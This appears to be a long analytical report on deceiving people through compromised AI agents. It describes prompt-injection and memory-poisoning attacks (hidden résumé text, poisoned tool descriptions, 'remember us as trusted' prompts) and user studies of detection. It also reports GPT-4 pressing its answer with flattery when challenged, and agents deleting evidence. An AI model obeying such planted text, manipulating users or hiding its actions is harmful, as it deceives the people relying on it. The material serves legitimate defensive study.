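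Two days after publication, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) concluded from this timeline that OpenAI did not appear to have fixed the problem. The duplicate label suggests that OpenAI already knew about some version of the problem, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI was working on a fix.

Permiso showed that the attack could work, but it gave no success rate, reported no real victims and didn't test whether people would believe the notice. As in ordinary phishing, a victim would still have to click the link and then do something harmful on the site. But the attack puts the link in a place that many people trust more than their inbox.

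### Companies that ask to be remembered

Microsoft found a milder form of deception in real use. Some company websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that, when clicked, opens the visitor's own assistant and submits a pre-filled prompt. Along with a request for a summary, the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

This differs from most of the attacks described so far because the company's text arrives as if the user had typed it. A model trained to put its user's instructions above retrieved material would therefore tend to follow it. The user could see the extra request by hovering over the button and reading the full link, but few people inspect a link when they expect a summary.

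Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. In most of the prompts Microsoft published, the companies only asked the assistant to treat a site as an authority on some subject. In the most aggressive ones, they tried to put whole paragraphs of marketing copy, with product features and selling points, into the assistant's memory.

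Many of the companies may not have developed the technique themselves. Microsoft traced it to ready-made tools, including a software package called CiteMET and website plugins. Sellers advertise these tools as a way to build a presence in AI memory, so a marketing department can use them without knowing anything about prompt injection.

There is much less evidence that these prompts worked than that companies tried them. Microsoft illustrated the technique with a fictional website, which an assistant saved in its memories as a trusted source. For the real prompts, Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request or whether any later recommendation changed. It said that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Still, some of the prompts probably worked, since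 several models in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues readily saved false preferences even though they had only read the text in a document.

Microsoft's examples of harm are hypothetical. In one, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a planted memory. Microsoft says this isn't a thought experiment, but only the attempts to plant recommendations were real. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, treats the harm as real because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts, but an attempt to bias an assistant isn't in itself harm to its user. The entry's AI-generated summary also attributes the attempts to over 50 companies, though that figure appears to be the number of prompts.

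It is hard to tell how common the practice is. Microsoft calls it widespread but found only 31 companies doing it in 60 days. However, the search covered only links in emails, and most of these buttons are presumably on web pages it would have missed, so the true number could be far higher.

### Where self-promotion becomes poisoning

Microsoft compares the memory prompts to two older abuses, SEO poisoning and adware. Much of the work businesses do to rank well in search engines is legitimate, but in SEO poisoning someone manipulates a search engine to push a site up the results. Adware stays on a person's device and shows advertisements they never agreed to. The memory prompts also persist on the user's side without clear consent.

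When a firm asks an assistant to remember it as a trusted source, the user is misled about why the assistant later recommends it. They assume that the assistant compared the options, when the firm had arranged the result in advance. This is so even if the firm's claims are true. The firm may deserve the trust, and its owners may sincerely think it does, but the user still doesn't know the reason for the recommendation.

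A lasting effect isn't enough to make something poisoning either. The Android Authority page with Keverenge's article has a button inviting readers to make the site a preferred source on Google. Readers who click it also give the site a lasting advantage, but they can see what the button does. The summary buttons produced the same kind of advantage but were presented as a way to get a summary.

A reasonable test for poisoning is whether the text tries to control the assistant's behaviour without the user's knowledge. A web page that calls its invoicing software the fastest in the world is advertising, even if the claim is absurd. It would be poisoning if the page told assistants to list that software first in every future conversation, however good the software is.

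The test leaves some hard cases. A company could print a request to AI systems in plain view at the bottom of a page, where almost nobody would read it. The request is technically open, but if an assistant obeys it, its user knows no more than if the text were invisible, so it should probably count as poisoning. Fake customer reviews contain no instructions, but they corrupt the information an assistant relies on, and they would be dishonest even if only people read them.

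Companies that run AI services will have to draw this line in practice, as search engines did with web spam. According to eWeek, Google has introduced new spam rules for its AI search features because planted web content could manipulate them.

### OWASP's separate categories

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of the most serious software risks, published a list for AI agents on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. In this list, poisoning an agent and exploiting its user's trust are separate risks. The sixth entry, memory and context poisoning, covers attackers who plant false content in an agent's memory, its context or the collections it searches. The ninth, human-agent trust exploitation, covers attackers who exploit a person's excessive trust in what an agent says, for example to get a fraudulent request approved.

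The sixth entry covers what happens to the agent, and the ninth covers what happens to the person. Agent-mediated deception usually involves both. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, illustrates the ninth entry with an assistant that tells a finance worker a supplier payment is safe because the assistant has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory influenced that check, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. This example could also illustrate the sixth entry.

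Keeping the categories apart is useful because a company can protect an agent's memory and still have staff who approve whatever the agent recommends. But a team responsible for only one entry may miss how the two problems combine. The list's tenth entry, rogue agents, is also loosely defined. It includes both agents that an attacker has compromised and agents like Replit's that went wrong without an attacker, although the two need quite different investigations.

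The evidence for the two entries is also uneven. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and wrote that its risks were not theoretical. They cited an attack on Google Gemini's memory as an example of memory poisoning. For the exploitation of trust, they said that polished explanations had misled people into approving harmful actions, but named no incident.

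## Why people believe a compromised agent

Someone who gets an email from a stranger about the price of a taxi will probably ignore it. The same person may accept the same price from their own agent without a second thought. The usual explanation has four premises:

1. People who delegate a task ask whether it is done, not whether the answer is safe.
2. The agent restates outside material in its own voice, which hides where the material came from.
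3. People check automated output too little.
4. Questioning the agent doesn't help, because it defends its answer.

If all four claims were always true, a successful attack on the agent would nearly always mislead the user too. Each has some supporting evidence but also exceptions, and the claim about questioning the agent is the weakest.

### Delegating a task

Li and colleagues argue that people who delegate a task become absorbed in finishing it. One participant said, "I didn't notice any risk alerts as I was more focused on solving problems." But everyone in their experiment worked with an agent, so the results can't show whether delegating made people less careful.

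*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison. Dark patterns are interface designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box. Some participants worked alone on websites containing 16 types of dark pattern, while others watched an agent use the sites and could stop it at any time.

People who watched an agent mostly did better. For example, 80.0% of them avoided harmful default settings, compared with 33.3% of those working alone. Tang and colleagues count 14 of the 16 designs as improvements, but the share of people who avoided the trick rose for only ten. It stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. These results still contradict the simplest version of the premise, that delegating makes people careless.

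However, participants often escaped a trick without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Otherwise, they tended to accept its choices without further thought. They also noticed fewer dark patterns than people working alone, because they looked mainly at what the agent was looking at. One participant said that the agent had clicked on a product and "I did not even see other ones."

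This kind of supervision would work poorly against many of the attacks described so far, because a compromised agent may do nothing unexpected. In the ride-price attack, the only sign of trouble is the fare, which the user has no particular reason to doubt.

People also don't delegate everything. Tang and colleagues' participants were happy for an agent to fill in forms or find a setting, but many wanted to make purchases themselves. Doing so protects users well against an agent that spends money without permission, but less well against one that skews a comparison, because they still choose from a list the agent wrote.

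### An answer in the agent's own voice

An email shows its sender and a search result shows its web address. When an agent summarises ten such sources in one paragraph without citing them, the user loses these clues and has to judge the paragraph by their opinion of the agent. That opinion is often favourable. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* explains that people are more open to new information from a source that seems knowledgeable and free from personal interests. An agent can easily seem to be both. If an attacker supplied the information, the user can't see whose interests it serves.

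Even people who watch an agent work may not learn why it chose something. In a study by Tang and colleagues, participants saw the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another, and 13 of them said they had to guess at its reasons. One assumed the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest. If an attacker's text had caused that choice, the participant would have come up with an innocent explanation for it.

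Agents don't always hide an attack, though. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, even the most vulnerable model gave some sign of what it had done in nearly half the cases where it took the harmful action. The user may also see the attacker's text. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of on-screen attacks against computer-using agents, assumes that nobody is watching, but acknowledges that real users might see the malicious message or pop-up and step in.

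The interface also affects how easily users can tell where information given in the agent's voice came from. In Permiso's demonstration of a false security alert, a label on the attacker's link would have given the user a clue about its source.

### How little people check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. According to the research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows incorrect advice, as when someone takes the more expensive ride because of a false fare. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when someone misses a deadline because the agent left a message out of the inbox summary.

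The bias is easy to overestimate, because a person who agrees with a system's wrong answer might have given the same answer without help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure from earlier research, which counts only cases where someone first gives the right answer and then abandons it after seeing the system's wrong one. Few studies of agents use this measure, but comparing users with people who had no help is a reasonable substitute.

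Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared how accurately people answered questions with and without a chatbot. They ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). In one of them, 359 people answered questions and could consult a chatbot that sometimes gave wrong answers. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people without assistance got about 46% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to roughly 31% when it was wrong. The drop of 15 percentage points below the unassisted score matters most here because it means that bad advice replaced correct answers people would otherwise have given.

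According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, people who opened the chat followed the chatbot's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. They caught some errors, rejecting bad advice nearly three times as often as good advice. The 79.8% covers only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, a little over half of the total. But access to the chatbot made people more confident even when it was wrong, and the pattern persisted when Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and gave feedback.

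People are also less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This is a problem with agents because people tend to give them time-consuming work, and much of that work is slow to check. A recruiter who wanted to verify a ranking of 200 applicants would have to read most of the résumés.

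Asking users for repeated approval seems to be an especially weak check. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show how often users miss dangerous ones. The website Hyrax reports a test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic check caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

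Anthropic used the comparison to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had a reason to want manual review to look bad, but that doesn't easily explain the decline within a session. The same users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. People apparently exercise judgment when they get one substantial thing to read, and much less when they have already handled dozens of small requests that day.

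Other evidence suggests that some users check agents' work closely. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who said they set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which a person and an agent together did better than an agent alone. But the interviews rely on self-reports and don't measure how many errors the developers catch, and experienced developers are better able to inspect an agent's work than most users.

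People also make the opposite mistake, called disuse, when they ignore an automated system that would have helped them. False alarms often cause disuse. A warning system for compromised agents could therefore fail because it warns too often, even if it detects every attack.

### Challenging GPT-4

A user who finds an answer odd will naturally ask the agent about it. Management consultants did this with GPT-4 in a study that Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The study, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group as they analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

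Many of the prompts asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions. It tended to argue harder for its original recommendation instead of reconsidering it:

- At first, it added statistics and other information that supported the recommendation.
- If the consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion.
- After further challenges, it drew on a wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch.

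The replies added little independent evidence because they came from the same source as the original claim. They could still easily look like the result of a successful check, since the consultant had asked a hard question and received calculations and an apology for a minor error.

The study supports the premise less than it first appears to. Walsh doesn't say how many consultants changed their minds or accepted a wrong answer. Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, defending the first recommendation wasn't necessarily a mistake. Accounts of the study's size also differ, with Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, giving 244 consultants instead of 72. Perhaps 244 took part in the wider experiment and 72 of them tried to validate the answers, but neither account explains the difference.

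More importantly, this study used a GPT-4 that nobody had compromised. How a compromised agent answers a user's questions probably depends on the attack. An agent that only passes on a false fare from a comparison tool will most likely repeat it, however politely or angrily the user asks. In the ride-price attack, the agent has both the true fare and the instruction in its context, so it might reveal them if the user asks directly.

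Some evidence supports this second possibility. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, the study of one-email attacks on memory, asking the agent to report its actions mostly exposed the attack. Asking what an agent did seems to work much better than asking whether it is sure. An attacker could counter this by planting a cover story along with the instruction, as some contestants had to do in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues.

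A model that gave way to every challenge would be no safer, because it would also abandon correct answers. When it gave way, the user would not be able to tell whether the challenge was justified.

### Nine tasks in HAT-Lab

The most direct evidence about compromised agents comes from Li and colleagues' experiment on their HAT-Lab platform. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a site that finds research participants. About 89% had at least a bachelor's degree, 39% worked in IT or another technical field, and half used AI every day.

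Each person did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. The material was realistic and included PDF résumés, a simulated mailbox and a complete code repository. The tutorial encouraged people to concentrate on the work.

| Task for the agent | Source of the problem | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advertisement | A letter spelled "University" as "Universität" |
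| Choose the best job candidate | Hidden layer in a PDF résumé | The agent credited a candidate with false qualifications |
| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire | The report gave a dangerously high score to a patient who was not severely depressed |
| Assess a candidate's code | Comment in the code | The assessment was flawed |
| Research a question on the web | Malicious page among the search results | The agent stopped searching and made up citations |
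| Suggest a software library | Planted guide in the agent's knowledge base | The agent recommended a malicious package with a misleading name |
| Book a medical appointment, then a flight | Poor separation between the two tasks | The flight booking mentioned the user's heart surgery |
| Review and answer email | Malicious email | The agent sent personal information to the attacker and deleted the evidence |
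| Compare rides | Poisoned tool description | The agent added $10 to a competitor's fare |

The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks worked in 98.9% of test runs. GPT-4o was a sensible choice because Li and colleagues wanted nearly every participant to have the same experience. However, the results apply only after an attack has succeeded, and some newer models are much harder to attack successfully.

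In a questionnaire for each task, participants reported whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing. People who could also describe how the attack worked counted as having identified it.

### What the warnings changed

Each participant in the experiment saw one of three warnings. The first group got a single notice at the start, much like a cookie banner. The second saw a small icon and a caution beside every answer. In the third, a dialog box interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

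| Warning | Noticed something | Technical experts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder with every answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Only 2.7% of people identified the attack with the one-time notice, compared with 17.2% with the interrupting alert, partly because most people missed the notice (only 24% reported seeing it). Even with the alert, people reported nothing unusual in three quarters of cases, although a dialog box had just interrupted them over a suspicious answer.

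The alert helped most when people could check the answer easily. In the web research task, the share of people who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the one-time notice to 50% with the alert. In the cover letter task, it rose from 6.3% to 40%. The gains were much smaller for comparing rides (7.9% to 15%) and handling email (9.3% to 15%). Li and colleagues suggest that people can quickly look over a letter or a search result, while checking a travel plan or whether an email is authentic takes more thought. This fits the experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer errors when correcting them took more work.

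These figures come from a small sample. If 60 participants saw the alert, as the results indicate, only about 20 did each task. The 15% for comparing rides would then be about three people, and the rise from 7.9% could easily be chance. The rise for web research is too large to dismiss as chance. The cover letter result may also reflect the attack more than the effort of checking, because a German word in an English letter is easy to spot once something prompts the reader to look.

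Among people who missed the attack, those who saw the regular reminder or the alert often reported a larger increase in trust than those who saw only the one-time notice. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was carefully designed.

Li and colleagues also conclude that users value the interruption, because people in the alert group rated the experience highly. But within that group, people who missed the attacks despite the alert gave a higher average rating (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed one (3.96).

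### Experts and sceptics

Technical experts noticed slightly less than other participants with every kind of warning. The gap also appeared in the coding tasks. No expert using the one-time notice questioned the malicious library, compared with 8.1% of other participants. For assessing code, the figures were 9.1% for experts and 13.5% for others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They think experts judged the quality of the agent's output but took the process that produced it for granted.

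The figures don't establish that experts are worse than other people at noticing a compromised agent, though they may be. The table that compares the two groups gives no significance test. The percentages for the one-time notice work out to experts noticing something in 14 of 207 cases and other people in 33 of 342. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues also assigned the medical and coding tasks to people with relevant backgrounds, so the "general users" in those tasks weren't typical of the public. The safer, though still worrying, conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

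Confidence didn't help people notice attacks either. Before the experiment, about 75% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems in AI output, but they noticed attacks at a rate of 8.0%, compared with 8.9% for the rest.

Trust during the task seemed to matter far more. People with little trust in the agent's answer noticed something 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for those who trusted it more. Li and colleagues treat low trust as a predictor of noticing, but the questionnaire asked about trust after people had seen the output. Someone who spots a strange citation will naturally report less trust in the answer, so noticing may have caused the distrust.

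People's attitudes from before the experiment don't have this problem. The 85 people who noticed at least one attack had started with slightly less trust than the other 218 (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale), and more of them had had bad experiences with AI. They also reported checking somewhat more, but Li and colleagues give the p-value for that difference as 0.045 in the text and 0.054 in the table, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. A sceptical attitude probably helps people a little in noticing attacks.

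Li and colleagues also contrast knowing about a risk with acting on it. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of its attacks. However, in the sample questionnaire, the question that asks for this rating first reveals the manipulation. People who learn that an agent has exaggerated a patient's depression score will call that serious, but this doesn't mean they had the danger in mind while they worked. It isn't clear whether participants answered each questionnaire straight after the task. If they did, they had good reason to expect a second attack, which would make the low rates more striking.

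### How far the HAT-Lab figures can go

Li and colleagues describe 8.6% as the share of participants who noticed something, but it appears to be a share of encounters, and each person had three. The group with the one-time notice had 183 people, and 8.6% of 183 is 15.7, not a whole number of people. That group had 549 encounters, however, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. The other two rates similarly match 36 and 45 out of 180 encounters. Counted by person, 85 of 303 participants (28%) noticed at least one attack, which is still a minority but gives a rather different impression from the headline figure.

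Li and colleagues write that random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results use groups of 183, 60 and 60, and they don't explain the change. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so part of the alert's apparent benefit could come from differences between the people who saw it and those who didn't.

A bigger limit is that no group worked with an uncompromised agent. People find odd things in honest output too, and an answer of "unsure" counted as noticing. If 5% of people would have reported something unusual about a normal agent, only 3.6 of the 8.6 percentage points would reflect the attack. People who saw the alert could also have reported a problem because they had just read in a dialog box that there was one. This affects the identification rates less, because they counted only correct descriptions. Those rates also rose with the alert.

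Participants also reported for themselves whether they noticed a problem, so some may have sensed one and said nothing. Noticing also isn't the same as avoiding harm. Some people may have missed the false fare and still chosen the cheaper ride, perhaps because they disliked the other company. The two main measures don't include people's final choices. In the email task, the agent deleted the evidence, so users who noticed nothing weren't necessarily careless.

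The interrupting alert appears only when the output is suspicious. In the experiment, the researchers knew where the attacks were because they had planted them. A real product would need software to recognise compromised answers, and that software would miss some attacks and interrupt people over harmless answers. HAT-Lab shows what a warning can do if such a detector works, so 25.0% is an optimistic figure for the real world.

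One of the nine tasks involved no attacker. The agent included information about heart surgery in a flight booking because it failed to keep two jobs separate. This is a serious privacy fault but not agent-mediated deception, yet the overall rates include this task.

None of these problems makes it likely that most people would have caught the attacks. False alarms can only raise the reported detection rate, so the true rate cannot be higher than the reported one. The exact percentages are much less reliable, especially the comparisons between small groups.

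### A trial with a neutral assistant

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a control group, which HAT-Lab lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants, all running GPT-4o. A neutral assistant tried to help. A manipulative one had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a harmful option, with imaginary points for succeeding. The third had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

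Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. A shift counted as harmful if they moved to a harmful option. This before-and-after comparison is close to the strict measure of automation bias from the pathology study.

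In emotional decisions, harmful shifts occurred in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. The difference of about 30 percentage points is a fair estimate of the hidden goal's effect. The control group matters because some harmful shifts occurred even with an assistant meant to help.

Sabour and colleagues report two sets of harmful-shift rates for purchases. The abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one, while the results section gives 28.3% and 61.4%. The hidden goal therefore added about 27 or 33 percentage points, a large effect either way. The reported effect size matches the results section, so 28.3% is more likely to be the figure they analysed.

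The psychological tactics added almost nothing, so an attacker who can give an assistant a false goal apparently doesn't need to know any psychology. With the assistant that was given the tactics, harmful shifts occurred in 59.6% of purchases and 41.5% of emotional decisions. The tactics may even have made people more suspicious. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who used this assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the simpler manipulative assistant and nobody for the neutral one. Nobody had asked about motives, so others may have had suspicions that they didn't mention. But 86.8% of people found the simpler manipulative assistant helpful with purchases.

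The experiment is only an indirect test of compromised agents. The researchers wrote the hidden goal into the assistant's own instructions, which an outsider normally can't do. The assistant could also argue for that goal over ten turns, while a poisoned document may change only one sentence of an answer. The decisions were hypothetical, and people might have been more careful with their own money. Still, participants had the same reason to trust the assistant as a compromised agent's user has, because they thought it was there to help them.

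### When people become suspicious

Participants resisted more in emotional decisions than in purchases. They started with the best option and stayed with it in 29.9% of emotional cases, compared with 12.6% of purchases. Sabour and colleagues link this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine. More people may also have known the best answer to an emotional problem from the start. Someone who has argued with a friend before can compare the advice with that experience, but few people know what an unbranded fitness tracker should cost.

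The way a request is made can also make people wary. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues had 502 people chat with either ordinary chatbots or ones secretly instructed to collect personal details. Some of the malicious chatbots asked bluntly, some gave useful answers first, and some responded with sympathy and stories about other people.

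All the malicious chatbots obtained more information than the ordinary ones. The blunt ones and those that led with useful answers collected the most, but people found them intrusive and more often gave them false details. The sympathetic ones collected less, but people trusted them as much as the ordinary chatbots and were equally unlikely to report lying to them. The experiment didn't test compromised agents, since these chatbots were malicious from the start, but it suggests that suspicion depends more on how a request sounds than on what it is for, and a compromised agent can sound exactly as it did before.

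Stafford argues more hopefully, in *Language models are persuasive*, that people give models the benefit of the doubt because the models have mostly earned it, and that people would withdraw their trust if models began to spread lies. That seems right for a model that becomes unreliable in general. It offers less protection against an attacker who needs a false answer on only one task in 200, because the agent may be honest on the other 199 and the user's good opinion of it would be accurate on average.

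Good experiences can make people check less. A teacher in HAT-Lab said they had believed that AI output needed double or triple checking, "but this was just fine". The agents this teacher had just used were almost certainly compromised or faulty, given how reliably the attacks worked.

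## Deceiving someone through their agent compared with deceiving them directly

QuickRide could mislead a traveller directly, for example by texting them that MetroHail is charging $30 today. Li and colleagues argue that going through the agent is more effective, because people are wary of strangers' messages but trust a helper they have given a job to. However, their experiment included no direct messages, so it didn't test this claim.

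### When the agent route wins

For a single attempt, the agent route is more effective only if

P(agent is compromised) × P(user accepts the result) > P(direct message works)

or *c* × *a* > *d* for short. A user "accepts" the result if they end up believing or choosing something they otherwise wouldn't have.

If the traveller's agent follows poisoned tool descriptions 40% of the time, and half of the users who see the false fare book QuickRide because of it, the attack changes 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of bookings. If the text message would change only 5%, attacking through the agent is four times as effective.

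If the operator switches to a model that follows such descriptions 1% of the time, and 90% of users accept the false fare, the attack changes 0.9% of bookings. A text message that worked 4% of the time would be more than four times as effective, even though most users believe the agent.

Since *a* can't be more than 1, deceiving someone through their agent is less likely to work than deceiving them directly whenever *c* is smaller than *d*. Evidence that people believe compromised agents therefore can't show on its own which route works better. The chance of compromise matters at least as much, and in the tests of tools and documents described earlier it ranged from under 1% to about 50%, depending on the model. Many attempts fail even against weaker models. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the most successful strategy worked in fewer than one attempt in twenty.

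In practice, *c* can be lower than the published rates because attackers can't control whether or when an agent reads what they have planted. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with an agent's task, makes this point.

### One page that many agents read

Deceiving people through their agents can succeed less often per attempt and still mislead more people, because an attacker who plants a web page gets a new attempt each time another agent reads it. In the unfavourable numbers used earlier, 1% of agents follow the page and 90% of their users accept the result. If 10,000 agents read the page, it misleads 90 people on average. Sending the direct message to 1,000 people, with a 4% success rate, misleads 40.

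This depends on how many agents read the page. About 4,400 would have to read it to match the 1,000 messages. The direct attacker can also send more messages, and 2,250 would mislead 90 people too. They would cost less than $70 at three cents each, which is roughly what researchers have paid to produce personalised phishing emails.

The figure of 90 is an average, and the actual number could be far from it. If all 10,000 agents run the same model, and the planted text either fools that model or doesn't, a 1% rate could mean a 99% chance of misleading nobody and a 1% chance of misleading 9,000 people. The result of a mass mailing is more predictable because the recipients differ from one another.

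Planted instructions already exist on the open web. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instructions aimed at AI systems, on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. Some may come from site owners who object to AI systems using their pages. The count also doesn't show how many agents obeyed the instructions.

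### Selling books through a chatbot

The best evidence on how far an assistant can steer someone's choice comes from shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each participant chose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

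One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. In one of these four groups, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. One of those three groups also got a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

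| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across people. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

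Choosing at random would have produced a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing search with chat increased how often people chose one by only 4.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to persuade people added another 34.4 points, so the increase came mainly from that instruction rather than the chat format.

The chatbot seems to have persuaded people largely by talking down the alternatives. It added caveats to the other books or described them briefly and blandly, and these two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. Salvi and colleagues didn't assign the tactics at random, so this is only a correlation.

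An agent might also steer people through the questions it asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated a shopping assistant that asked one question before a separate model chose between two products. When the assistant was told to ask about the sponsored product's strong point and avoid the rival's, sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70%. Only mentioning to the assistant that the platform would benefit had no effect. The shoppers were also simulated, so the test doesn't show how real people would respond.

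Most of Salvi's participants didn't notice the steering. Some bias was reported by 22.3% of the group that met open persuasion without labels and 14.6% of the group that met concealed persuasion. But concealed persuasion also produced about 60% fewer extra sponsored choices than open persuasion. An attacker would presumably face the same trade-off between steering people strongly and staying hidden.

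The labels and warning had no statistically significant effect on choices. That result is less certain than it looks, because the groups with and without labels came from separate experiments run two weeks apart, and people were not randomly assigned between them.

This study gives only limited support to the claim that deceiving people through their agent is more effective than deceiving them directly. The researchers acted as the operator and wrote the chatbot's instructions, whereas an outside attacker would first have to compromise it. The stakes were also low. When participants could swap their book for a one-dollar bonus, only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book. Most importantly, the search group saw no sales pitch, so the rise from 22.4% to 61.2% reflects the difference between a pitch and no pitch. To compare the two routes, the study would have had to show the search group the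 same pitch in an email or beside the search results.

The results do help with estimating *a*. About 27% of people chose a sponsored book without any persuasion and 61% did with it, so the pitch changed roughly a third of choices. If a direct message works 4% of the time and *a* is 0.34, the attacker has to compromise the agent in more than about 12% of attempts to do better. If *a* is 0.9, that threshold falls to about 4.4%.

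### How often phishing works

Phishing is the most studied form of direct manipulation, and its measured success rates vary widely. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people recruited around universities. The share who clicked the link was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent by itself, and 56% when the AI system had some human help.

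Those figures are high partly because participants had told the researchers what they studied or worked on and had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so a relevant message wasn't a surprise. Each group also had only about 25 people.

Later studies found much lower rates. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 older volunteers, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked at least once. Of the 268 emails, 12 (4.5%) worked. The per-email rate is the one to use for *d*, since the condition concerns single attempts.

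Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a far larger test on about 7,700 staff at a German university. Given only an email address, their software searched the web, wrote a profile of the person and composed an email to suit. These emails got clicks 10.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for generic ones. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people got clicks 24.2% of the time.

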